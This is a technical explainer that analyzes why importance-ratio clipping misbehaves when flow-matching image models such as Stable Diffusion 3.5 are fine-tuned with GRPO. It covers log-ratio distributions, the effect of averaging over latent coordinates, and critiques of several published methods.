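# Why importance-ratio clipping fails across denoising steps when flow models are trained with GRPO

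## How flow models are trained with GRPO and what clipping is meant to do

Flow-matching models are neural networks that turn random noise into images or video over a series of small steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, two widely used text-to-image systems, work this way. Pretraining teaches such a model to imitate a large collection of images. Since 2025, many researchers have added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several images for a prompt, an automatic scorer rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. The usual algorithm for this stage is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers first developed for language models.

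GRPO uses clipping to stabilize training. Clipping drops a sample from the update once the model's probability of producing it has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. In flow models, this doesn't seem to work as intended. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that the importance ratio, the quantity that clipping limits, is off-center and varies with the noise level. They think this is why some models' images get worse while their reward keeps rising. To judge that claim, we need to know what clipping should do and when it can take effect, which is less often than the formulas suggest.

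### The straight path and the missing probabilities

Take an image $x_0$ (in practice a compressed version of one, the latent, which is a list of $D$ numbers) and a list $x_1$ of $D$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Flow matching joins the two with a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

So $t = 1$ is pure noise and $t = 0$ is the image. A point moving along this line has the constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. During pretraining, the network $v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ learns to predict that velocity from the noisy point $x_t$, the time $t$ and the text prompt $c$ by minimizing the squared error. Many image-noise pairs could have produced the same $x_t$, so the best prediction is the average of their velocities.

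Generation runs the line backwards. The sampler starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted velocity:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\,\Delta t.$$

This procedure is deterministic once the initial noise is drawn, which is a problem for GRPO. Like other policy-gradient methods, GRPO treats generation as a sequence of actions and learns by raising the probability of actions that led to good results. Here the current latent and the prompt fully determine the next latent. After an update, the model moves $x_t$ to a slightly different point, so the move it made before the update now has probability zero. One can compute a density for the finished image by tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes volume, but this takes a lot of computation with so many coordinates. Each starting noise also yields only one image, so training cannot explore by comparing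 alternative moves from the same latent.

### Turning each step into a Gaussian draw

Two groups published nearly the same way out in May 2025: Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*. Both replaced the deterministic walk with a random one that, for small steps, passes through the same distribution of latents at every $t$. In the Flow-GRPO form, a denoising step is

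$$x_{t-\Delta t} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + s\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad s = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t},$$

$$\mu_\theta(x_t,t) = x_t - \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\bigl(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\bigr)\right]\Delta t.$$

(The Flow-GRPO paper prints a plus where this has a minus, because its time increment is negative on the way from noise to image.)

In the second term in the bracket, $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise $x_1$, since $v_\theta$ estimates $x_1 - x_0$. The sampler therefore takes the ordinary step, removes some more of the estimated noise, and replaces it with fresh noise. The extra removal lowers the noise variance by about $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$, and the fresh noise adds $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$ back. These changes balance exactly only for very small steps, so the balance is rough in Flow-GRPO, which uses just 10 steps to generate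 training images.

The number $\sigma_t$ comes from a noise schedule, which rises with $t$ in Flow-GRPO and stays constant in DanceGRPO. The network has no influence on it. What the network controls is the mean $\mu_\theta$, and the next latent is a draw from a Gaussian around that mean with standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate. That gives GRPO the action probabilities it was missing:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-\Delta t} - \mu_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2}{2s^2} + \text{const}.$$

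In reinforcement-learning terms, the state consists of the prompt, the time and the current latent, and the action is the next latent. The reward comes only at the end, when the scorer rates the finished image.

### Advantage, ratio and the clipped objective

For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ images, 24 in Flow-GRPO and 12 in DanceGRPO. GRPO scores each image against its own group:

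$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Four images with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every denoising step of an image then receives that image's advantage, even though some steps surely affected the reward more than others. Xue and colleagues start all the images for one prompt from the same initial noise, so that any difference in reward comes from the noise injected during denoising.

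To learn from these images, training needs to know how the model's behavior has changed since it produced them. Call the version that generated the batch the old policy. The importance ratio of a sampled step is its density under the current policy divided by its density under the old one:

$$r = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)}, \qquad \log r = \frac{\|x_{t-\Delta t}-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-\Delta t}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

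The constants cancel because both policies use the same $s$. The ratio is above 1 when the current mean is closer than the old mean to the latent the sampler drew. For example, suppose that in a single coordinate $s = 0.1$, the old mean is 0, and the sampler drew 0.1. If training moves the mean to 0.01, the log-ratio is $(0.01 - 0.0081)/0.02 = 0.095$ and the ratio is about 1.10. Moving the mean to 0.03 gives a ratio of about 1.29.

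The importance ratio starts each batch at 1 only if its denominator is the old policy, as it is in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) prints the pretrained reference model in the denominator instead.

Multiplying the advantage by the ratio reweights samples from the old policy to stand in for samples from the current one. Each ratio corrects only for its own denoising step and doesn't account for the different latents the current policy would have reached earlier in the trajectory. The estimate is therefore reliable only while the current policy stays close to the old one, within a region called the trust region.

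An earlier algorithm, TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization, 2015), imposed the closeness directly, as a constraint on the divergence between the two policies. Solving that constrained problem is expensive for large networks. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a cheap substitute that needs only ordinary gradient steps: it limits the ratio of each individual sample. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, describe it as a first-order approximation to TRPO. GRPO took the device from PPO, and the flow methods took it from GRPO. Training maximizes

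$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{GT}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{i,\,t}\min\bigl(r_{t,i}\,A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{t,i},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $T$ is the number of denoising steps, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. The same clipped term serves as the generic GRPO recipe for flow policies in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

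### The four cases

When the importance ratio is inside the clip range, the two terms of the minimum are equal and every sample contributes a gradient. Outside the range, whether a sample contributes depends on the sign of its advantage and on whether the ratio is above or below the range.

| Advantage | Ratio | Term the minimum selects | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 + ε | (1 + ε)A, a constant | No gradient |
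| Positive | Below 1 − ε | rA | Gradient still raises the step's probability |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε | (1 − ε)A, a constant | No gradient |
| Negative | Above 1 + ε | rA | Gradient still lowers the step's probability |

People tend to get the last row wrong. Suppose $A = -1$, $r = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient is nonzero. With $r = 0.5$, the terms are −0.5 and −0.8. The minimum is the constant −0.8, so the gradient is zero.

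As the table reflects, clipping should stop an update that has already gone far enough but never one that undoes a mistake. All samples share the same network weights, so learning from the other images in a batch can easily make a step from a good image less likely. The second row of the table allows training to correct this. Ping and colleagues count this asymmetry among the useful features of PPO and keep it in their own method.

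Only one limit can therefore remove a sample's gradient, the upper limit if its advantage is positive and the lower limit if it is negative. If the ratios in a batch were spread evenly around 1, clipping would restrain samples with positive and negative advantages about equally. If the ratios were mostly on one side of 1, clipping would restrain one group and leave the other nearly unrestrained.

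Even when it works as designed, clipping does not keep the ratio inside the clipping range. A clipped sample contributes zero gradient, so it does nothing to pull the ratio back. Before the sample is clipped, its gradient is nonzero, and one large parameter step can move the ratio from well inside the range to well outside it. After that, the optimizer's momentum and gradients from other samples, which update the same weights, can push the ratio further out. Wang, He and colleagues made this point about ordinary PPO in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019).

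Clipping compares the current policy only with the one that generated the current batch. Each new batch resets the comparison, so a model can drift a long way over hundreds of batches without any ratio leaving the clipping range. To limit this long-run drift, Flow-GRPO separately penalizes KL divergence from the pretrained model. Xue and colleagues omit that penalty by default because they saw little difference in performance without it.

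### When clipping can act

At the start of training on a new batch, the current policy is the old policy, so every ratio is exactly 1, no sample is outside the clip range, and the update is a plain policy gradient. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that if the two policies coincide at every iteration, the value of $\varepsilon$ has no effect. Clipping begins to matter only after the first parameter update, when training continues on images from a slightly older version of the model. This happens when the batch is split into minibatches with an update after each, or when training passes over the same images more than once. Language-model training has the same structure, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the clipped objective as GRPO's way of handling several updates after each round of generation.

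How much clipping is needed therefore depends on the number of updates per batch, but the Flow-GRPO paper states neither that number nor the clip range. The best evidence is the README of the official code, *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which recommends generating 48 groups of 24 images per round and accumulating gradients over half of the round's sampling batches before each parameter update. This gives two updates per round, assuming a single pass through the images. The README's May 2025 text, preserved in ecosyste.ms' *Flow-GRPO* (2025), already contains the setting, but describes it as one that "also yields good performance". It is a recommendation and may not match the runs in the paper. The worked example in verl-omni's *Flow-GRPO* (2026), a later independent implementation, also makes two updates. It generates 512 images from 32 prompts and splits them into two minibatches of 256, with one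 gradient step each.

With two updates per round, clipping can occur only in the second. The first update uses 576 of the round's 1,152 images, and every ratio is 1 at every denoising step, so nothing is clipped. The second update uses the other 576, and by then the policy is exactly one parameter update away from the one that generated them.

Clipping plays a larger role in DanceGRPO's published settings, which use four updates per iteration and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001. A sample with a positive advantage is therefore clipped once its ratio exceeds 1.0001. These settings are for training without classifier-free guidance, a technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. With guidance, DanceGRPO uses only one update per iteration, because more made training unstable. Clipping has no effect on a single update from fresh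 samples, so failed clipping is a poor explanation for any problems in such a run.

The ratio should start at 1, but in practice it can differ slightly because the program that generates images and the program that trains on them can compute different log-probabilities for the same step. This happens because of rounding, or because a different batch size slightly changes the network's output. The official README therefore recommends fp16 arithmetic over the less precise bf16, and it reports that the discrepancies are larger at low-noise steps. FLUX cannot generate valid images in fp16, so its users have to use bf16. With a clip range as narrow as DanceGRPO's, a discrepancy of 0.0002 in the ratio is enough to clip a sample before the first update on the batch.

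## The distribution of the importance ratio at one denoising step

After an update on a batch, the ratios spread away from 1. The Gaussian form of the denoising step determines how they spread.

### Deriving the log-ratio

Fix a latent $x_t$, and let $\Delta\mu = \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{old}}$ be the amount by which training has moved the mean of the next step. The old policy drew the next latent, so $x_{t-\Delta t} = \mu_{\text{old}} + s\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. Substituting this into the formula for the log-ratio gives

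$$\log r = \frac{\|s\epsilon\|^2 - \|s\epsilon - \Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

The second square expands to $\|s\epsilon\|^2 - 2s\,\epsilon\cdot\Delta\mu + \|\Delta\mu\|^2$. The $\|s\epsilon\|^2$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\log r = \frac{\epsilon\cdot\Delta\mu}{s} - \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

The first term is random and the second is fixed. Only the component of the noise along $\Delta\mu$ enters the first term, and that component is a single standard normal number, $z$. Both terms therefore depend on one quantity:

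$$\lambda = \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{s^2}, \qquad \log r = \sqrt{\lambda}\,z - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, call $\lambda$ the path variance. It is the squared distance the mean has moved, measured in units of the step's noise. The log-ratio is normally distributed with mean $-\lambda/2$ and variance $\lambda$. In the earlier one-coordinate example, the noise was 0.1 and the mean moved by 0.01, so $\lambda = 0.01$. The sampler had drawn a point one standard deviation out in the direction of the move, so $z = 1$ and the log-ratio is $0.1 - 0.005 = 0.095$, as before. (In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues define $\Delta\mu$ as old minus new, which flips the sign of the noise term and changes nothing else.)

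The derivation requires both policies to add the same amount of noise, as they do here. If the network also predicted the noise level, the derivation would have extra terms.

The fixed term, $-\lambda/2$, is the negative of the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one, which is the average of $\log(p_{\text{old}}/p_\theta) = -\log r$ over samples from the old policy. Ping and colleagues describe the log-ratio as a signal, the negative of this KL divergence, buried in noise of about the same size. This is fair near $\lambda = 1$, where the signal is −0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. For smaller updates it understates the relative size of the noise, which shrinks more slowly than the signal. At $\lambda = 0.04$, the noise is ten times as large as the signal.

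### Negative mean, low median, and a mean of exactly 1

It is easy to run together three facts about this distribution. The mean of the log-ratio is negative, at $-\lambda/2$. The median of the ratio is below 1, at $e^{-\lambda/2}$, because half of all draws have $z$ below zero. But the mean of the ratio under the old policy is exactly 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r] = \int p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,dx = \int p_\theta(x)\,dx = 1.$$

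These facts are compatible because a positive log-ratio moves the ratio further from 1 than a negative log-ratio of the same size. A log-ratio of +1 gives a ratio of 2.72, which is 1.72 above 1, while a log-ratio of −1 gives 0.37, which is only 0.63 below 1. Most ratios are slightly below 1, and a few are far above it. The variance of the ratio is $e^{\lambda} - 1$.

GRPO-Guard reports a mean importance ratio below 1 and attributes it to the negative mean of the log-ratio. This explanation doesn't work for the full ratio, whose mean is 1 however negative the mean of the log-ratio is. This leaves open what quantity GRPO-Guard measured.

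The paper's plots almost certainly show the averaged ratio, which has no guaranteed mean of 1. Training code computes it by averaging log-probabilities over the latent coordinates instead of summing them. Sampling error could also bring the average of full ratios below 1 if $\lambda$ were large, because the mean of 1 would then depend on rare, enormous ratios that an ordinary batch usually doesn't contain. At $\lambda = 10$, the variance is about 22,000, so the average of a few hundred ratios would typically be well below 1. But the paper notes that its ratios typically lie within 0.001 of 1. If full ratios had a standard deviation of 0.001, $\lambda$ would be one millionth and the log-ratio's mean would be half a millionth below zero. That is 1/2,000 of the standard deviation, which is too small to see in a histogram.

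### How often samples cross the clip range

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping can begin at ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, or log-ratios of −0.223 and 0.182. The normal distribution then gives the share of samples beyond each bound.

| Path variance λ | KL divergence | Median ratio | Below 0.8 | Above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 15.5% | 15.6% |
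| 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 61% | 25% |

At $\lambda = 0.04$, about 16% of samples lie beyond each bound even though the distribution has shifted left, because 0.8 is further from 1 than 1.2 is on a log scale. The two effects cancel when $\lambda = -\log(1-\varepsilon^2)$, which is close to $\varepsilon^2$. When $\lambda$ is smaller, samples cross the upper bound more often than the lower one. $\lambda$ must be well above $\varepsilon^2$ for the left shift to unbalance clipping in the way GRPO-Guard describes.

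Only the upper bound stops positive-advantage samples, and only the lower bound stops negative-advantage ones. At $\lambda = 1$, clipping would stop about 25% of the positive samples and 61% of the negative ones if the sign of the advantage were unrelated to the noise in this step. Wang and colleagues say that the shift prevents positive samples from reaching the clipped region. This is too strong for the full ratio, because some positive samples would still be clipped.

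Ping and colleagues use the $\lambda = 1$ case to make a different criticism, that samples drawn from the same latent share the same KL divergence, but the sampler's noise determines which ones cross a bound. This problem doesn't require an imbalance between the two sides. At $\lambda = 0.04$, where they are nearly even, 31% of samples still fall outside the range, although the policy change is the same for all samples.

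The spread also makes estimates of the new policy's performance less precise. A common measure of this precision, the effective sample size, is the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. For these ratios, it is $e^{-\lambda}$ times the actual number of samples, or 96% of it at $\lambda = 0.04$ and 37% at $\lambda = 1$.

### When a sample has influenced the update

The derivation treats $\Delta\mu$ as fixed and $\epsilon$ as fresh noise, so it assumes that the policy change does not depend on the noise in the sample whose ratio we are computing. The published derivations make the same assumption without justification.

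The assumption nearly holds under the settings that the Flow-GRPO README recommends, because the two updates in a round train on different images. The rewards of the images used in the second update may still slightly affect the first update through the group averages. The assumption fails when training makes another pass over the same images.

In the one-coordinate example, suppose the old mean is 0, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the sample has a positive advantage. If the sampler drew 0.1, training on that sample moves the mean up, say to 0.01, and the log-ratio is 0.095. If the sampler drew −0.1, training moves the mean down to −0.01, and the log-ratio is again 0.095. The ratio rises in both cases because the update is meant to make the sample more probable. If the mean had moved to 0.01 for reasons unrelated to this sample, the draw of −0.1 would have had a log-ratio of −0.105.

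With many coordinates the effect can be much larger. If there are 10,000 coordinates and the mean moves toward the sample by 0.1% of the sample's noise in each one, the small gains add up to a log-ratio of about 10. A move of the same length in an unrelated direction has $\lambda = 0.01$ and typically changes the log-ratio by only about 0.1. Real updates won't line up this closely with one sample's noise, since all samples share the network's weights, but even a slight alignment can outweigh the $-\lambda/2$ shift. Reusing samples therefore pushes those with positive advantage toward the upper clipping bound and those with negative advantage toward the lower one.

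The new policy's dependence on the samples also removes the guarantee that the mean ratio is 1. Reweighting old samples gives an unbiased estimate of a new policy's reward only if the new policy is independent of those samples. *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Hao and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general reinforcement learning, a single, sufficiently small gradient step on the samples makes the estimate too high on average, provided the gradient varies from one set of samples to another. The theorem covers unclipped ratios for whole trajectories, so it doesn't give the size of the bias in Flow-GRPO.

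Wang, Priye and colleagues compared the log-ratio's predicted mean and variance with measurements from a training run. They trained a very small version of Stable Diffusion 3 to make compressible images, using eight denoising steps and training on each batch of samples five times. Their code averaged the log-ratio over the $D$ coordinates, which divides the predicted mean by $D$ and the predicted variance by $D^2$. At the last denoising step, the predicted and measured means were both −0.0027. The measured variance was $7.3\times10^{-7}$, more than twice the predicted $3.3\times10^{-7}$.

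The match in the mean is good evidence for the $-\lambda/2$ term, but it is a weak test of independence. Advantages sum to zero within a group, so the upward push on good samples and the downward push on bad ones should roughly cancel in the batch average, though they would still add to the variance. Pooling samples from different latents would also add to the variance, since the prediction holds for one latent at a time and $\lambda$ differs between them. The published averages can't distinguish these two explanations for the variance. Comparing the mean log-ratios of positive-advantage and negative-advantage samples would help.

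### What language models share, and what they don't

The average log-ratio under the old policy equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative unless the two policies are identical. This negative bias occurs with every kind of policy, including language models. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call it a key distinction from language models and trace it to the squared term in the Gaussian density. Ping and colleagues call it intrinsic to Gaussian policies, which is true but not specific to them.

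If a language model is choosing between two tokens, and the old policy gives each a probability of 0.5 while the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, with a mean of exactly 1. The log-ratios are 0.182 and −0.223, with a mean of −0.02, the same negative bias as in the Gaussian case with $\lambda = 0.04$.

People who train language models use this fact routinely. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* presents the average difference in log-probability as the way to measure KL divergence from samples. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) shows that the mean and the spread are also linked for any smoothly varying family of policies when the change is small, because half the average squared log-ratio is then close to the KL divergence. In a test on Gaussians, this approximation was off by 0.2% at a KL divergence of 0.005 and by 25% at 0.5. For a Gaussian step with fixed noise,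 by contrast, the variance of the log-ratio is exactly twice the KL divergence, however large the change.

In a language model, a token's ratio depends heavily on how likely the token was to begin with. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, although very little probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, just inside the usual clip range, although the policy has changed much more. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) likewise found ratios tightly clustered around 1 where the old policy was nearly certain, and widely scattered for unlikely tokens. A denoising step in a flow model has no counterpart to the nearly certain token, because the sampler adds noise to every coordinate.

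The number of coordinates matters more. A language model's action is usually one token, while a flow model's action sets all $D$ coordinates of the next latent, and $\lambda$ is the sum of their squared shifts. If training shifts one coordinate by 1% of its noise standard deviation, $\lambda$ is 0.0001 and the ratio barely changes. If it shifts 10,000 coordinates by that much, $\lambda$ is 1 and 86% of samples have ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

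The shift can be much larger in actual training. In the small test model of Wang, Priye and colleagues, the squared shift at the last step averaged 0.0054 per coordinate. Their figures imply about 16,400 coordinates, which puts $\lambda$ near 89 and the median of the full ratio near $e^{-44}$. Almost every sample's full ratio would fall below a lower clipping bound of 0.8.

The same difficulty arises in language models when the action is a whole response. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) splits the sampled KL estimate into one term per token in the same way. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to clip whole responses, but changes in a few tokens could make the full ratio fluctuate dramatically, so they divided the log-ratio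 by the number of tokens. Their clip limits were 0.0003 and 0.0004 for responses, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for single tokens. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the length-normalized ratio, unlike the full ratio, does not correct exactly for the change of policy. Flow-model code averages the log-ratio over the latent's coordinates within a single denoising step, which also reduces fluctuation but gives up the exact correction.

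## What averaging over latent coordinates does to clipping

The full log-ratio of a denoising step is a sum with one term for each of the latent's $D$ coordinates. Flow-GRPO's code divides this sum by $D$ before exponentiating it. The result is the averaged ratio, $\bar r$:

$$\log \bar r = \frac{1}{D}\log r, \qquad \bar r = r^{1/D}.$$

Training compares the $D$-th root of the importance ratio with the clip range. *GRPO-Guard* gives its formulas for the full ratio, and the root appears only in code.

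Bytedance (2026) adapted Flow-GRPO's sampler file for the verl-omni library. The adapted file computes a Gaussian log-density for each coordinate and then averages over every dimension except the batch, for both Flow-GRPO's and DanceGRPO's versions of the step. The same averaging line, with the same comment above it, appears in Black's (2023) *modeling_sd_base.py*, which is part of the code for DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models that predates both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they built Flow-GRPO on Black's DDPO code. Neither file includes a reason for averaging.

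The verl-omni documentation for the correction that Wang and colleagues proposed also suggests that the log-ratio is averaged over the latent's dimensions. The correction averages the squared shift of the mean over those dimensions before adding it to the log-ratio, which cancels the log-ratio's negative mean only if the log-ratio is an average too.

Bytedance's file also has an option for coefficients-preserving sampling, an alternative way of adding noise. For this option, the code omits the division by $2s^2$, which multiplies the averaged log-ratio by $2s^2$ and moves the result further from a probability ratio. The calculations below are for the standard Flow-GRPO step.

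### A mean below 1

Dividing the log-ratio by $D$ divides its mean and its standard deviation by $D$:

$$\text{mean of } \log\bar r = -\frac{\lambda}{2D}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } \log\bar r = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{D}.$$

Wang, Priye and colleagues derive both. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates and $\lambda = 1$, the averaged log-ratio has a mean of −0.00005 and a standard deviation of 0.0001.

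Because the shift and the spread shrink by the same factor, the distribution of the log-ratio keeps its shape. What changes is the effect of exponentiating it. Averaged log-ratios are so close to zero that $\bar r$ is almost exactly $1 + \log \bar r$, without the rare, very large values that keep the full ratio's mean at 1. The exact mean is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\bar r] = \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda}{2D}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{D}\Bigr)\right),$$

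which is below 1 whenever the policy has moved and there is more than one coordinate. GRPO-Guard's explanation of the left shift therefore works for the averaged ratio.

Averaging also takes away the ratio's original purpose of reweighting old samples. Wang and colleagues note that ratios as close to 1 as theirs have a negligible direct effect on the gradient. With such weights, the second update on a batch treats the old policy's images almost as if the current policy had drawn them. The ratio still decides which samples clipping drops, but it does very little else. (Averaging also divides every policy gradient by $D$, but optimizers like Adam largely cancel a constant factor.)

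### Why the clip range is 0.0001

In language-model training, a typical clip range is 0.2, the default in nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* documentation. Wang and colleagues use 0.0001 for their baselines and describe it as the Flow-GRPO setting. DanceGRPO also uses 0.0001.

The number of coordinates explains most of the difference. Liu and colleagues train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 512 × 512 pixel images. The model's autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and stores 16 numbers at each position, so the latent has 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 coordinates. For the averaged ratio to reach 1.2, the full log-ratio would have to reach about 11,900, so a clip range of 0.2 would never clip anything. Zheng and colleagues also divided the log-ratio by the number of terms, which is why their limits for whole language-model responses are very small.

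A clip range of 0.0001 puts only a loose limit on the full ratio, even though the number is small. Clipping $\bar r$ at 1.0001 is the same as clipping the full log-ratio at $65{,}536 \times 0.0001 = 6.55$, or the full ratio at about 700. The lower bound of 0.9999 corresponds to a full ratio of about 1/700. Flow-GRPO therefore keeps reinforcing a denoising step until its probability density has risen about 700-fold, whereas a language model with the usual clip range stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20%.

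Liu and colleagues warn in the README that training with Flow-GRPO-Fast, a variant that trains on only one or two denoising steps per image, may crash unless the clip range is relatively small. They don't say whether the upper or lower bound prevents the crash.

### The upper bound is almost out of reach

A sample crosses the upper bound when its full log-ratio, $\sqrt{\lambda}\,z - \lambda/2$, exceeds $D\log(1+\varepsilon)$, which is very close to $\varepsilon D$ for such a small $\varepsilon$. Solving for $z$, the number of standard deviations by which the noise must favor the new policy, gives

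$$z > \frac{\varepsilon D + \lambda/2}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = \frac{\varepsilon D}{\sqrt{\lambda}} + \frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{2} \;\ge\; \sqrt{2\varepsilon D}.$$

The first term is large when the policy has barely moved, because the ratios have not spread far enough to reach the bound. The second is large when the policy has moved a lot, because the whole distribution has shifted left. Their sum has a minimum of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon D}$, which occurs when the two terms are equal, at $\lambda = 2\varepsilon D$.

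With 65,536 coordinates and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this minimum is 3.6 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much about 0.015% of the time, so no policy change of any size can put more than about 1 in 6,800 samples above the upper bound.

The lower bound has no such protection. At $\lambda = 2\varepsilon D$, which is about 13 here, the average of $\log\bar r$ is $-\varepsilon$, so half of all samples are below the lower bound.

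| Path variance λ | Typical shift per coordinate, as a share of the noise | Above 1.0001 | Below 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | Under 1 in a billion | Under 1 in a billion |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| 13.1 | 1.4% | 0.015% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 0.001% | 98% |

Only the upper bound can clip a sample with a positive advantage, so training keeps reinforcing nearly every denoising step from the better images, however far the policy has moved, while dropping more and more of the steps from the worse images. GRPO-Guard claims that positive samples don't reach the clipped region, which is too strong for the full ratio but about right for the quantity that the code clips.

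The upper bound stops working because $\varepsilon D$ is 6.55 instead of about 0.18. Wang and colleagues blame the Gaussian form of the policy, but that can't be the whole cause. With the full ratio and a clip range of 0.2, the same Gaussian step would put up to 27% of samples above the upper bound, with the maximum at $\lambda \approx 0.36$.

The lower bound acts roughly like a limit on KL divergence. The average of $\log \bar r$ is minus the KL divergence per coordinate, and as $\lambda$ grows, the noise in individual samples shrinks relative to this average. Once the KL divergence is well above $\varepsilon D$, nearly every sample is below the bound. This is similar to a trust region, which limits how far the policy may move from the old one, but here the limit applies only to samples with negative advantages.

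### Changing the clip range or the resolution

Shrinking the clip range would only partly fix the problem. A full ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0000028 after averaging. (GRPO-Guard's clip range is of this order, but it applies to a normalized ratio on a different scale.) With the smaller $\varepsilon$, the upper bound would work again for small policy changes, but the imbalance would remain for larger ones. At $\lambda = 13$, about 3% of samples would be above the upper bound and 96% below the lower one.

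Rounding would also become a bigger problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, which leaves only 23 representable values between 1 and the new upper bound. The discrepancies between sampling and training code that the README describes could easily be larger than the whole range.

Changing the image resolution while keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed also changes the effect of clipping, because the minimum distance to the upper bound, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of $D$. For a 16-channel latent of a 256-pixel image, $D$ is 16,384 and at most 3.5% of samples can cross a bound of 1.0001. At 1,024 pixels, $D$ is 262,144, the minimum distance is 7.2 standard deviations, and at most about two in ten trillion samples can cross the same bound.

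### When the noise and the update are not independent

These percentages are calculated from the published formulas and assume that the policy change is unrelated to the noise in the sample. When training reuses an image with a positive advantage, a very small move toward that image's own noise is enough to reach the upper bound.

Suppose an update moves the mean toward the sampled latent by a fraction $c$ of the sample's noise in every coordinate. Then $\Delta\mu = c\,s\,\epsilon$, and the averaged log-ratio is

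$$\log\bar r = \Bigl(c - \frac{c^2}{2}\Bigr)\frac{\|\epsilon\|^2}{D} \approx c,$$

because $\|\epsilon\|^2$ is close to $D$ when there are many coordinates. A shift of 0.01% of the noise takes the ratio to 1.0001.

So the 0.015% limit is not guaranteed to hold in every training setup. It does agree with Wang and colleagues' finding of no ratios above the upper bound in Flow-GRPO, which suggests that any alignment between updates and individual samples was weak in those runs.

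### The audit on a miniature model

The experiment on a very small Stable Diffusion 3, described in the previous section, directly tests the formulas for the averaged ratio. Wang, Priye and colleagues, who call it an audit, used a public pipeline for debugging code. Each run lasted 50 epochs, with 32 samples per epoch and training batches of eight. They repeated the run three times from fresh random initializations and averaged the statistics over the last 50 updates.

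At the last denoising step, the median averaged ratio was 0.9973, so the left shift is plainly there in a working implementation.

The predicted and measured means are both −0.0027, but this match is a weaker test than it looks because the prediction uses the measured shift of the mean, $\Delta\mu$. Once $\Delta\mu$ is known, the $-\lambda/(2D)$ term follows algebraically, so only the noise term could have made the two means differ. That term averaged about 0.00002, less than 1% of the 0.0027 shift. The audit therefore confirms that the code computes the formula correctly and that the noise term nearly cancels over a batch, but it doesn't test whether $\lambda$ can be predicted before an update.

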